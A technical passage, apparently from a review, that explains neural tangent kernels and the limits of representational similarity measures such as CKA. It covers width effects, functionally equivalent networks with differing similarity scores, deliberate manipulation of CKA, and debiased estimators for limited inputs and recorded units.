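A bias is a trainable constant added to a pre-activation. The derivative of the output with respect to the biases of layer l is δ_l, so the biases contribute G_l to the kernel. The layer's term becomes (K_(l−1) + 1) ∘ G_l, with 1 added to every entry of the Gram matrix. The output bias adds 1 to every entry of Θ, and centring removes this constant. Adding hidden biases that start at zero to both D and E would leave their outputs unchanged but lower the CKA of their tangent kernels from 0.94 to 0.91.

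A network with several outputs, such as a classifier with one output per class, has separate gradients for each output. Its kernel therefore has a block for every pair of outputs c and c′, with entries ∇f_c(x) · ∇f_c′(x′). In each layer's term, the Gram matrix is the same in every block, but the gradient matrix changes. Each output has its own weights in the output layer, so that layer adds its usual Gram matrix to the blocks that pair an output with itself and nothing to the cross blocks, which pair different outputs. According to Shan and Bordelon, all the cross blocks are zero in infinitely wide networks, and the remaining blocks are identical. In trained networks of ordinary width, the blocks for different outputs come to differ.

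Shared weights complicate the formula more. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position of an image, so the gradient of the filter is a sum of outer products, one for each position. The dot product of two such sums involves every pair of positions p and q:

Σ_p Σ_q (a_p(x) · a_q(x′)) (δ_p(x) · δ_q(x′))

Here a_p is the patch of activations that the filter takes as input at position p, and δ_p is the gradient at the filter's output there. The Gram matrix of the flattened layer contains only the sum of the products at matching positions, so it is no longer enough to compute the term. For example, if one image has an edge on the left and another has the same edge on the right, their flattened activations may have a dot product of zero. Learning to respond to the edge in the first image still changes the response to the second, because the layer applies the same filter at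 both positions.

An attention layer in a transformer applies the same query, key and value matrices to every token, or piece of text. Each matrix contributes a sum of this form, with its own gradients and with tokens in place of image positions.

### Infinitely wide networks

An ordinary network's NTK depends on its random starting weights and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel at the start of training converges to a limit that depends only on the network's depth, the function φ and the variance of the starting weights. They also proved that the kernel stays at this limit throughout training. The proof requires dividing each layer's weights by the square root of its width, so that sums over more and more units don't grow without bound.

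The starting kernel converges because of the law of large numbers. With this scaling, each entry of a layer's Gram matrix is an average over its units. In a wide random network, the units behave like independent draws, so their average approaches its expected value whatever the particular draw. The limiting kernel follows from the kernel of the network with one layer fewer. Leaving out the biases, the rule is

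Θ^(l+1)(x, x′) = Θ^(l)(x, x′) · E[φ′(u)φ′(u′)] + E[φ(u)φ(u′)]

where u and u′ are the pre-activations of one unit for the two inputs. In the limit these follow a Gaussian distribution. The last term is the expected Gram matrix of the last hidden layer, which describes learning in the output weights. The product before it describes learning in all the layers below.

For the running example, consider a network with one very wide layer of ReLUs whose weights are independent standard Gaussian draws. The slope of a ReLU is either 0 or 1, so E[φ′(u)φ′(u′)] is the probability that a unit is active for both inputs. For inputs at an angle α, this is (π − α)/2π, which equals 3/8 for (1,0) and (1,1). Their dot product is 1, so the hidden weights contribute 0.375. The output weights contribute 0.53, the expected product of the two activations, which brings the kernel entry to 0.91. The full table is:

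| | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| (0,1) | 0.16 | 1 | 0.91 |
| (1,1) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 2 |

Every random start gives this same table in the limit, so the tangent kernels of any two such networks have a CKA of 1. The same is true of their hidden layers before training.

The kernel stays fixed during training because each weight needs to move only slightly when a very large number of weights move together. The activations of individual hidden units also barely change, but the small changes add up to a substantial change in the output. Lee and colleagues proved that, for the squared loss and a sufficiently small learning rate, the gap between a network's outputs and those of the fixed-kernel solution shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width.

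Experiments at finite widths agree with the theory. Jacot and colleagues computed the kernel of a four-layer network for points on a circle, at widths of 500 and 10,000, with ten random starts for each width. The average kernel was nearly the same at both widths, but the individual kernels varied less at the larger width. After 200 training steps, the narrower networks' kernels had grown noticeably, while those of the wider networks had hardly changed.

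Lee and colleagues measured how fast these two effects shrink as networks get wider. In networks trained on 128 handwritten digits, the change in the kernel during training shrank roughly as one over the width. The gap between a network's starting kernel and the infinite-width limit shrinks more slowly, as one over the square root of the width. Making a network a hundred times wider would reduce the first by a factor of about a hundred and the second by a factor of about ten. In such wide networks, two copies' tangent kernels differ mostly because of their random starting weights.

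These results help interpret the finding of Boix-Adserà and colleagues that, at equal depth, wider networks look more alike. The theory predicts a similar trend even if the hidden layers learn nothing, so the finding alone doesn't show that wide networks are better at finding the same solution. Comparing untrained networks of the same widths would show how much of the similarity was there before training. That initial similarity can't be the whole explanation for every network, though. Kornblith and colleagues found that trained early layers were much more like each other than like untrained ones, so training had moved them to a shared arrangement.

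Networks with the same tangent kernel can also make different predictions, because their predictions depend on their initial outputs as well. In the solution for a fixed kernel, the initial output f_0 depends on the random starting weights. Training removes its effect on the training inputs, but on a new input x the term f_0(x) − k(x)ᵀΘ⁻¹f_0 remains. Two infinitely wide networks with different starting weights therefore change identically in response to the same errors but generally make different predictions on new inputs.

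Networks used in practice have finite width, and for them the fixed kernel is only a first-order approximation to training, as *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) points out. One can still compute the NTK of a trained network at its current weights, and this kernel describes how the network would respond to the next small training step.

### Comparing trained networks by their tangent kernels

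Few studies have compared trained networks in this way. The most direct comparison is in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025). In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities instead of the correct labels. These probabilities contain extra information, for example that a picture of a cat looks more like a dog than like a truck. The researchers wanted to know why distillation helps most when the student has little data. With a tenth of the images in CIFAR-100, it raised the student's accuracy from 35% to 61%, but with all of them it added only about two percentage points.

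One possible explanation is that distillation gives the student the teacher's internal representation, even though the student sees only the teacher's outputs. To test this, Lanzillotta and colleagues trained pairs of students with the same design on the same data, one from the teacher and the other from the labels. Comparing the students' last hidden layer with the teacher's gave no consistent result when done unit by unit, but it did when they compared the Gram matrices with CKA. On image data, the distilled students were closer to the teacher than the students trained on labels were, especially when they had trained on a small share of the data. Distilled students that had started from different random weights also resembled one another more than any other pair of networks did.

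Lanzillotta and colleagues then tested whether the resemblance extended to earlier layers. For small convolutional networks trained on a version of CIFAR-10, they used CKA again to compare the NTKs of the teacher and both kinds of student. They describe the NTK score as an overview of how well the features agree across all the layers. The scores followed a similar trend to those for the last hidden layer as the share of data varied, but they were generally lower. The researchers conclude that the effect of distillation is easiest to see in the last hidden layer.

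The decomposition suggests a more cautious interpretation, because the NTK contains the gradient similarities as well as the features. Its score could be lower because the earlier layers differ or because the later weights use the same features differently, as in D and E, and the total score doesn't show which. Distillation also didn't always go with more similar representations. In language models, the student trained on labels often had a last hidden layer more similar to the teacher's than the distilled student did.

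*On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) used the NTK to predict representations instead of comparing two kernels directly. Self-supervised networks learn from unlabelled images, typically by giving similar representations to altered copies of the same image. After training networks with three such methods, the researchers computed each network's NTK on 1,000 pairs of altered images and used it to predict the network's representation. The alignment between predicted and actual representations was 0.45 to 0.51, about the same as the alignment between representations learned by different methods (roughly 0.4 to 0.5).

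*The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) reports that CKA between the NTKs of different networks was "very noisy and sensitive" in practice. The same study also compared networks' kernels with the labels, and the result depended on the norm used in the denominator. Shortly before the loss dropped, the alignment rose with one norm but sometimes dipped with the Frobenius norm, which CKA uses. One possible source of noise is that a tangent kernel depends on the weights above each layer as well as those below it, so it varies with more of the random starting weights than a Gram matrix does.

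The NTK also takes a lot of computation and memory. For n inputs and c outputs, the full matrix has nc rows and nc columns. Baratin and colleagues used batches of only 100 images, which with ten classes gave a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix. With ten classes, the 10,000 images that Boix-Adserà and colleagues used to compare networks would give a matrix of ten billion entries, or about 80 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Each row also requires a gradient with one entry per parameter. For a ResNet-18 with 11.5 million parameters, the gradients for a batch of 100 images and ten classes would contain 11.5 billion numbers. In a fully connected network, the decomposition avoids storing these gradients because it uses only the activations and the gradients with respect to the pre-activations.

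Another difficulty is that the NTK depends on how the network is parameterized. Jacot and colleagues multiply the weights by scaling factors that do not change which functions a network can compute, but do change the derivatives with respect to the weights and therefore each layer's share of the kernel. Lee and colleagues point out that networks with and without these factors train identically if each layer's learning rate is adjusted to compensate. The plain NTK assumes the same learning rate for every parameter, so if the rates differ between layers, each layer's term must be multiplied by that layer's rate.

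The same problem arises between two networks written in the same way. Doubling D's hidden weights and halving its output weights gives a network D′ that computes the same output as D for every input. But in the tangent kernel of D′, the output layer's term is four times as large as in D's, and the hidden layer's term is a quarter as large. The CKA between the two kernels is 0.92, lower than the 0.94 between D and E, which compute different functions.

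| | Same function | CKA of hidden layers | CKA of gradient matrices | CKA of tangent kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and E | No | 1 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| D and D′ | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |

The low score for D and D′ is correct, because the two networks would learn differently with the same learning rate in every layer. They would learn identically if the rates were chosen to offset the rescaling. Comparing the Gram matrices and the gradient matrices separately in each layer removes the dependence on scale and shows that D and E differ only in how the output depends on the hidden units. The separate scores leave out how much each layer contributes to learning, which depends on the learning rates as well as the weights.

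## The case that matching representations need not mean matching computation

Networks D and E have identical hidden layers but compute different functions. Sceptics about representational comparison think such mismatches are common. They also expect to find networks that compute the same function from quite different hidden layers. If they are right, a similarity score by itself is weak evidence about whether two networks solve a problem in the same way.

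### One function, many similarity matrices

A two-layer linear network with hidden weights W₁ and output weights W₂ maps an input x to W₂W₁x. Raghu and colleagues argued for ignoring invertible changes to the hidden layer because the output weights can undo them. The same fact is a reason to doubt that similarity matrices track what a network computes, since these changes generally alter the matrix unless they are rotations or reflections.

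The four networks below all output x₁ + x₂. A and B have the hidden layers of the running example, and F and G are new.

| Network | Hidden activations | Output weights | CKA with A | CKA with F | Error from noisy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁, x₂ | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| B | x₁, 3x₂ | 1, 1/3 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| F | 0.84(x₁ + x₂), 0 | 1.19, 0 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.03 |
| G | x₁ + x₂, 10(x₁ − x₂) | 1, 0 | 0.95 | 0.003 | 0.70 |

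The last column gives the mean squared error on the three probe inputs after adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every weight.

F represents (1,0) and (0,1) as the same point because their coordinates have the same sum. A keeps them apart, although its output doesn't depend on the difference. In G, the difference accounts for almost all the variance, but its output weight is zero. By CKA, A is much more similar to G than to F, and F and G have almost no similarity. Yet all four networks give the same output for every input.

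Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived formulas for all the weights that reach the lowest possible training error in such a network. With no further condition on the weights, the hidden layer can arrange its representations in almost any way that keeps the information the output needs. Requiring the combined map W₂W₁ to be as small as possible doesn't reduce this freedom, because it constrains only the product, not W₁ and W₂ separately. To illustrate this, they took a task of placing items in a hierarchy and chose optimal weights that arranged the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant. The outputs were still correct, but the similarity matrix no longer reflected the hierarchy.

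The training data do determine the similarity matrix completely under either of two stricter conditions. The first minimises the sum of the squared weights in both layers, as F does, and the second minimises the squared hidden activations plus the squared output weights. Only a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer then remains free. However, the two conditions generally lead to different matrices. In the hierarchy task, minimising the activations gave a matrix that mirrored the hierarchy, while minimising the weights gave one that mixed the hierarchy with the similarities among the inputs.

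Braun and colleagues also moved the weights randomly among equally good solutions and tracked the similarity scores. RSA correlations fluctuated unpredictably whenever one of the two networks came from an unconstrained family, whether or not the networks computed the same function. Linear regression scores depended more on the networks' families than on whether their functions matched.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can fall to zero between networks that compute the same function, and notes that duplicating units is enough. Suppose two networks share two uncorrelated units of equal variance, but one network has 100 copies of the first unit and the other has 100 copies of the second. Their CKA is 0.02. Adding noise that does not affect the output can also lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows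 that adding enough of this noise to one of two identical representations can lower their CKA to about √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions in the original representation and P is the number of probe inputs. For ten dimensions and 10,000 inputs, that is about 0.03.

A nonlinear network's hidden representations can also change while its predictions stay the same. Braun and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits. They then adjusted its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. Other changes, such as adding hidden units with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, preserve the output exactly and could also produce a similarity matrix unrelated to the task.

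### What training selects

An obvious objection is that people don't train networks to produce contrived examples like the elephant. Training reaches some solutions much more often than others, and if it favours those with a fixed similarity matrix, similarity scores can still be informative.

Braun and colleagues looked for pressures that would favour such solutions. Accuracy on new data doesn't favour them, because the solutions that do best on a second dataset still leave the hidden layer free. Robustness to noisy inputs doesn't either, because the extra error from input noise is proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖²_F, which is the same for all four networks in the table.

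Noise in the weights is different because it acts on each layer separately. For suitably scaled noise, the extra error depends on the sum of the squared hidden activations and the squared output weights, so only the solutions with a fixed matrix can minimize it. In the table, F does best and G does badly. Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern in ReLU networks, where adding useless units or rescaling existing ones made accuracy fall faster as the weights became noisier.

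Ordinary training may have a similar effect. Weight decay, a common penalty on squared weights, directly favours solutions like F. Braun and colleagues also cite evidence that gradient descent tends towards such solutions without an explicit penalty. Their own ReLU network, which started from small weights, already had a similarity matrix that reflected the digit classes before they manipulated it.

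The strength of this reply depends on how the network is set up. In the infinitely wide networks of the previous section, the hidden activations barely change during training. Two such networks trained on unrelated tasks would therefore keep the same hidden similarity matrix, and a perfect score between them would reflect their shared design and the distribution of their initial weights.

A symmetry in the task can also allow equally good codes to have different similarity matrices. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give the example of four ReLU units that encode a direction on a circle. The units' preferred directions, to which they respond most strongly, are 90 degrees apart. Turning all four by the same angle φ still lets a linear readout recover the encoded direction perfectly. But for four stimuli at 0,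 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the similarity between neighbouring stimuli is sin φ cos φ, which is 0 when the preferred directions line up with the stimuli and 0.5 when they fall halfway between them. The linear CKA between these two codes is 0.82.

Unlike the change in the elephant example, this is one that training could easily produce, because nothing in the task favours one angle over another. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth report that gradient descent with random batches, or a penalty on activity, can produce sparse codes that keep drifting, and that their similarity matrices drift too. The two codes are equivalent only for tasks that treat all angles alike, which would not be the case if upright images mattered more than tilted ones.

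### Moving points without moving the classes

The changes so far rearranged a whole layer, but CKA can also drop when only some of the points move, even if a classifier's outputs stay the same. In network A, the rule x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 separates (1,1) from the other two inputs. Moving the representation of (1,1) to (2,2) and then to (11,11) takes it farther from the boundary, so the same rule still works. But the CKA with the original representation falls to 0.60 and then to 0.32.

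Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derived the limit of this decline. Take a centred representation, leave a share ρ of the points in place, and move the rest a distance c in a single direction. As c grows, linear CKA between the original and the altered copy approaches

[ρ/(1 − ρ)] · (‖m‖² / E‖x‖²) · √R

where m is the mean of the points that stayed, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of the original points, and R is the participation ratio of the original representation's eigenvalues, roughly the number of dimensions it uses. At large distances, the altered similarity matrix records little except which points moved. The limit is therefore the original kernel's centred alignment with labels that mark the points as moved or unmoved. If the original representation hardly distinguishes these two groups, CKA ends up close to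 zero.

A single outlier can have this effect. With 10,000 inputs, ten effective dimensions and an outlier that started at an average distance from the centre, the limit is about 0.0003.

In one test, Davari and colleagues sampled 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions, then moved one cube away from the other. The distances within each cube stayed the same, but linear CKA between the original and moved points soon fell below 0.2, and so did RBF CKA with σ set to the median distance. RBF CKA with σ set to a fifth of the median stayed high, but this version did worse at matching layers in the test by Kornblith and colleagues.

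Davari and colleagues repeated the test on the last hidden layer of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. A linear classifier using this layer classified 10,000 training images with about 91% accuracy. They then moved the representations of a whole class in a direction that did not cross any of the classifier's boundaries. CKA fell almost to zero, although one linear classifier could still classify both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's representation also lowered CKA drastically, but only at much larger distances.

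They also trained networks to reach chosen CKA scores between their own layers while keeping their outputs the same. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Change to the scores | Using linear CKA | Using RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Raised between first and last layers | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| Raised between all layers | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Lowered between all layers | 85.4% | 84.3% |

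In the network trained for high CKA between all layers, part of one class had moved far from everything else, although the training objective did not specify this change. Davari and colleagues also made the table of scores between layers look like a Christmas tree or a carrot while keeping accuracy at 85.3% or above.

These experiments show that CKA can be manipulated, which matters most to someone who doesn't know how a network was made. Davari and colleagues give the example of freely available pretrained models. They also say that the transformations they studied may never come up in many applications, and that they don't mean to cast doubt on linear CKA or work that uses it. But something similar occurs without manipulation. They cite a finding by Nguyen and colleagues that a few dominant images cause the high CKA between the later layers of very large networks.

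A low score after such a shift reflects a real difference for some readouts. Harvey and colleagues showed that CKA describes readouts that have barely begun to learn. Moving a class far away makes it the first thing a new readout would learn, so the two versions differ for that readout, though not for a fully trained classifier, the kind Davari and colleagues tested.

### Simple features take up more room

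High similarity scores can also mislead. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses networks that compute two features equally well but represent one much more strongly. The experiments come from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024).

In the basic design, a fully connected network receives a list of binary values and must classify two independent features of it. The easy feature is a linear function of the input, while the hard one is highly nonlinear, and the natural way to compute it starts by adding four of the binary values. The researchers trained the network until it classified both features perfectly on new inputs, then examined the last hidden layer, from which the network reads both answers with a linear classifier.

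The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard feature explained only about 5%. Most units responded to the easy feature. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one.

This imbalance affects similarity scores because large components dominate them. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) confirms this by altering one principal component at a time. The change in CKA scaled with the square of the component's variance, while the change in the Procrustes cosine was proportional to the variance.

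Lampinen and colleagues show how this affects RSA. A network trained on both features was very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature were not very similar to one another either. In a version with several features of each kind, networks trained on the hard features were less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. RSA would therefore have ranked networks that solve different tasks as more similar than networks that solve the same task.

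The order of learning is part of the explanation. Networks usually learn simple features first, and features they learn early take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance but did not close it. Another reason is that a nonlinear feature can have several natural representations that no linear map connects.

Two networks can compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1, in different ways. One could use a unit for "at least one" and a unit for "both", and subtract the second from the first. Another could use a unit for "only the first" and a unit for "only the second", and add them. The first network gives (0,1) and (1,0) the same representation, while the second does so for (0,0) and (1,1). Each representation loses a distinction that the other keeps, so no function can convert either one exactly into the other. Over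 the four possible inputs, their linear CKA is 0.20.

Lampinen and colleagues report that such biases also occur in convolutional networks and transformers, and generally persist with different optimisers and with weight decay. A feature's share of the variance also depends on how common it is in the data. Switching to another similarity measure may not help much, because most measures depend on variance. In the basic design, a measure that ignored variance and weighted all dimensions of the last hidden layer equally would mostly compare dimensions that are irrelevant to the network's answers, because all but two are.

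Lampinen and colleagues' most extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. At every step, the encrypted values correspond to those of an ordinary computation, but they are designed to be unreadable without the key. A system can therefore compute systematically with representations that have no apparent structure. Homomorphic encryption is very slow in practice, and they suggest that such computational demands may push brains and trained networks towards simpler, more similar formats.

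They don't dismiss similarity scores. The network trained on both features resembles the easy-feature networks because it also performs the computation they perform, and changing its easy-feature representation changes its behaviour. But a high score isn't evidence that the rest of the computation matches. This also weakens the argument from convergence, since many networks could share their dominant features and still differ in the harder ones.

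### Different geometry, similar dynamics

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time, computing its new state (a list of activations) from the previous state and the new input. Its computation is how the state changes, so one can compare how two networks' states change as well as the states themselves.

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) combined four recurrent network designs with two activation functions, three widths and four strengths of weight penalty. They trained each combination from 30 random starts on each of three tasks. All 2,880 networks per task reached a low error.

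In the first task, three input channels occasionally carry a +1 or −1, and the network must keep reporting the latest value on each channel. A representative network stored each of the eight possible combinations as a stable fixed point, a state to which the network returns after a small disturbance. Between these were unstable fixed points that directed the state towards one memory or another. The researchers turned each network's fixed points into a graph by starting the network 100 times near each point and recording where it went.

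SVCCA grouped the networks by design and by activation function, even though they all solved the same task. CKA gave similar groupings. The graphs, however, were much more alike across designs. In the second task, producing a sine wave of a requested frequency, SVCCA again separated the designs, but the fixed points did not separate them. Near the fixed points, the networks oscillated at close to the requested frequency.

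The third task was to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. For this task, the researchers also ran untrained networks on the same inputs. A trained and an untrained network with the same activation function could be more similar by SVCCA than two trained networks with different activation functions. In that comparison, the score depended more on the activation function than on whether the network could do the task.

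This is strong evidence against using SVCCA or CKA scores to infer shared function across designs. The evidence that the dynamics are universal is weaker. A graph of fixed points leaves out distances, so it is bound to vary less than a measure that includes them. In the first task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues also had to discard the networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which made up less than 10%. In the third task, the fixed points differed by activation function, and the more elaborate designs spread the addition over many directions of the state, while the simplest used one. Whether these networks perform the same computation depends on whether these differences count as different methods or as different ways of carrying out the same method.

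### Comparing mechanisms and weights

One response to these objections is to compare the algorithms that networks use, rather than their activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify a network's algorithm and the components, called a circuit, that carry it out. This takes a lot of manual work for each network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without knowing what the algorithm is.

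They first make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact. They then use a measure based on linear maps to check whether a network's representations are closer to those of its own variant or those of the other network. If both networks follow the same algorithm, each outcome should be equally likely. The final score, congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if a network is always closer to its own variant. Differences that also arise among variants of one network therefore no longer count as differences in algorithm.

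Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list and two count duplicates. They made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so it also reflected broader similarities in method.

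They then tested pretrained language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia family. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This is consistent with those studies, although two Pythia models scored unexpectedly high with a GPT-2 model.

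A third experiment compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word or symbol with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all predictions and significantly higher for closing brackets and the punctuation that ends a sentence, which depend largely on grammar. There is no independent account of the mechanism to check this result against. Measuring congruity also requires identifying a circuit first, because one has to know which components can change without affecting the algorithm, so a mistake in finding the circuit could affect the score on the language tasks.

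Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, describe each layer by a graph of all the operations and weights that lead up to it. They train a second network to predict from two such graphs how similar the layers' representations are. The training targets are ordinary similarity scores, including CKA, GULP and mutual nearest neighbours. Reordering a layer's units only relabels the graph, so it does not count as a difference.

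The predictor could estimate similarity scores and find closely matching layers in networks it had not seen in training, without running them on any probe inputs. These networks came from collections that varied in width and depth. The predictor also picked out pairs of layers that worked well when stitched together, although its training included no stitching results.

The weights thus contain enough regular structure to predict similarity scores, but the method is still open to the sceptics' objections. Because it learns to reproduce CKA and similar measures, it should also reproduce their bias toward high-variance features. Lin and colleagues deliberately don't treat all networks that compute the same function as equivalent, and they cite Braun and colleagues to explain why. Networks A and G compute the same sum, but a correct prediction of their CKA with F would be 0.32 for one and 0.003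 for the other.

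## Can the scores be trusted?

The sceptics' objections would hold even if researchers could measure similarity perfectly. In practice, researchers estimate it from a limited set of inputs and, in brain recordings, also from a small share of the units. A pair's true CKA is the value that unlimited inputs from the same source would give. Too few inputs usually push the estimate above this value, and too few units push it below. The choice of inputs can also distort the estimate in either direction.

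### Why unrelated layers score above zero

Suppose two unrelated layers have d units each, and all their activations on n inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The numerator of linear CKA is the sum of the products K_ij L_ij over all pairs of inputs. When i and j differ, K_ij is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the value of L_ij, so these products cancel on average. K_ii and L_ii are squared lengths, each about d, so the n diagonal products are positive and add up to about nd².

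The denominator compares each layer with itself. It contains the same nd² from the diagonal, but here the other entries are squared, so they cannot cancel either. Each K_ij² averages d, and there are about n² of them. This gives

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d/(n + d)

Every input resembles itself in every network, and when there are few inputs, these self-comparisons make up much of the total. The score is therefore about 0.5 when the layers have as many units as there are inputs, and about 0.89 when they have eight times as many units as inputs.

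For layers of widths d₁ and d₂ compared on n inputs, the chance score is the square root of the product of d₁/(n + d₁) and d₂/(n + d₂). On 1,000 inputs, a layer of 1,000 units scores 0.21 with an unrelated layer of 100 units and 0.67 with an unrelated layer of 10,000, so a researcher looking for the best match would choose the wider one.

Real layers usually have lower chance scores than this, because most of their variance lies in a few directions. The same calculation with unequal variances gives R/(n + R), where R is the layer's participation ratio. A layer of 4,000 units with an R of 50 has a chance score of 0.05 on 1,000 inputs.

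Layers that do share something also score too high. Write b₁ and b₂ for the two layers' values of R/(n + R). Then

expected score ≈ √(b₁b₂) + √((1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)) × true CKA

For two Gaussian layers of equal width, this gives:

| Width | Unrelated layers | Layers with a true CKA of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| n/10 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| n | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 8n | 0.89 | 0.92 |

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that for Gaussian layers with a shared signal, however weak, the score tends to 1 as the width grows with n fixed. The effect also appears in trained networks. For image networks from two families, all tested on the same 1,024 images, the score a pair could reach by chance rose with its combined width (correlation 0.88).

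Mutual k-nearest neighbours has a much lower chance level. If two networks are unrelated and there are n inputs, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one network has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being among its k nearest neighbours in the other. The average score is therefore also k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 for k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, whatever the networks' widths. The researcher chooses k, unlike the width, so it can be the same in every comparison.

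In simulations with unrelated data, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that Procrustes similarity rose with width, as CKA did. The average canonical correlation peaked when the width was close to the number of inputs. RSA with a rank correlation stayed near zero, as expected, because it uses only the entries above the diagonal and subtracts their mean.

### Leaving out self-comparisons

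Since the diagonal causes the problem, the usual correction removes it. Le Song and colleagues derived an unbiased estimator of HSIC, the numerator of CKA, in 2007. Let K₀ and L₀ be the two uncentred Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero. The estimator is

[tr(K₀L₀) + (1ᵀK₀1)(1ᵀL₀1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK₀L₀1)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

The first term adds up the products for pairs of different inputs. The other two do the centring, again without comparing any input with itself. The formula needs at least four inputs. Using it for all three HSIC values in CKA gives debiased CKA, which can be negative.

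*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) used 1,024 inputs to compare a random layer of 1,024 units with other random layers of 10 to 250,000 units. Ordinary CKA rose steeply as the other layers got wider, while debiased CKA stayed at zero. The formula for unequal widths predicts that ordinary CKA will rise from 0.07 to 0.71.

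They then compared two convolutional networks with brain responses to the same photographs. The responses came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields. As a control, they shuffled the brain responses so that the responses no longer matched the photographs. With fMRI, ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the true order than for the shuffled one, and with MEG there was no difference. Debiased CKA was zero for all the shuffled data. For responses in their true order, it was zero with MEG and slightly positive with fMRI. It also showed an earlier finding that ordinary CKA had not shown clearly, which is that early visual areas best match a network's early layers and later areas best match its later layers.

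Shuffled brain data had lower ordinary CKA scores than random numbers in a matrix of the same size. Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA responds partly to a general structure that all brain responses share. There is a simpler explanation based on the chance formula, in which a lower participation ratio gives a lower chance score. Brain responses have a lower ratio than independent random numbers because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions, and shuffling does not change the ratio.

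### When some units are missing

Debiased CKA can still be far too low if the recording covers only some of the units. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that it then averages about

true CKA / √[(1 + (R₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (R₂ − 1)/Q₂)]

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of recorded units. For example, take two separate samples of 200 units from one representation with 300 equally important dimensions. Their true CKA is 1, but the formula gives 0.40. The cause is again a self-comparison, this time of units. The numerator compares units from two different samples. The denominator compares each sample with itself and so pairs every unit with itself, which makes it too large.

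Their estimator leaves out these pairs as well. It is still slightly biased, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased, but the remaining error was much smaller in their tests. In one test, they split the electrodes in one area of a monkey's visual cortex into two groups, so the CKA between the groups should be 1 on average. With few electrodes, ordinary and debiased CKA fell well below 1, while the new estimator stayed close to it.

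The correction also changed the interpretation of comparisons with artificial networks. Networks matched the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area, less well than they matched V1, an early one. But the corrected CKA between two monkeys was also lower for the late area, at about 0.3 compared with 0.6 for V1. Relative to the similarity between monkeys, the networks matched both areas about equally well.

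Chun and colleagues criticise Murphy's conclusion that debiasing makes scores comparable whatever the number of units. They point out that Murphy used random matrices with a true CKA of zero. Missing units lower the score in proportion to the true CKA, so this test could not reveal their effect.

*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* explains the same shortfall through the components of the Gram matrix. With few recorded units, only components with large eigenvalues roughly keep their original directions. Components with eigenvalues below a threshold, which depends on the ratio of inputs to recorded units, have directions that blend with those of other components. CKA adds up the overlaps between components, and this blending shrinks them. The theory closely matched results from random samples of a ResNet-18's activations.

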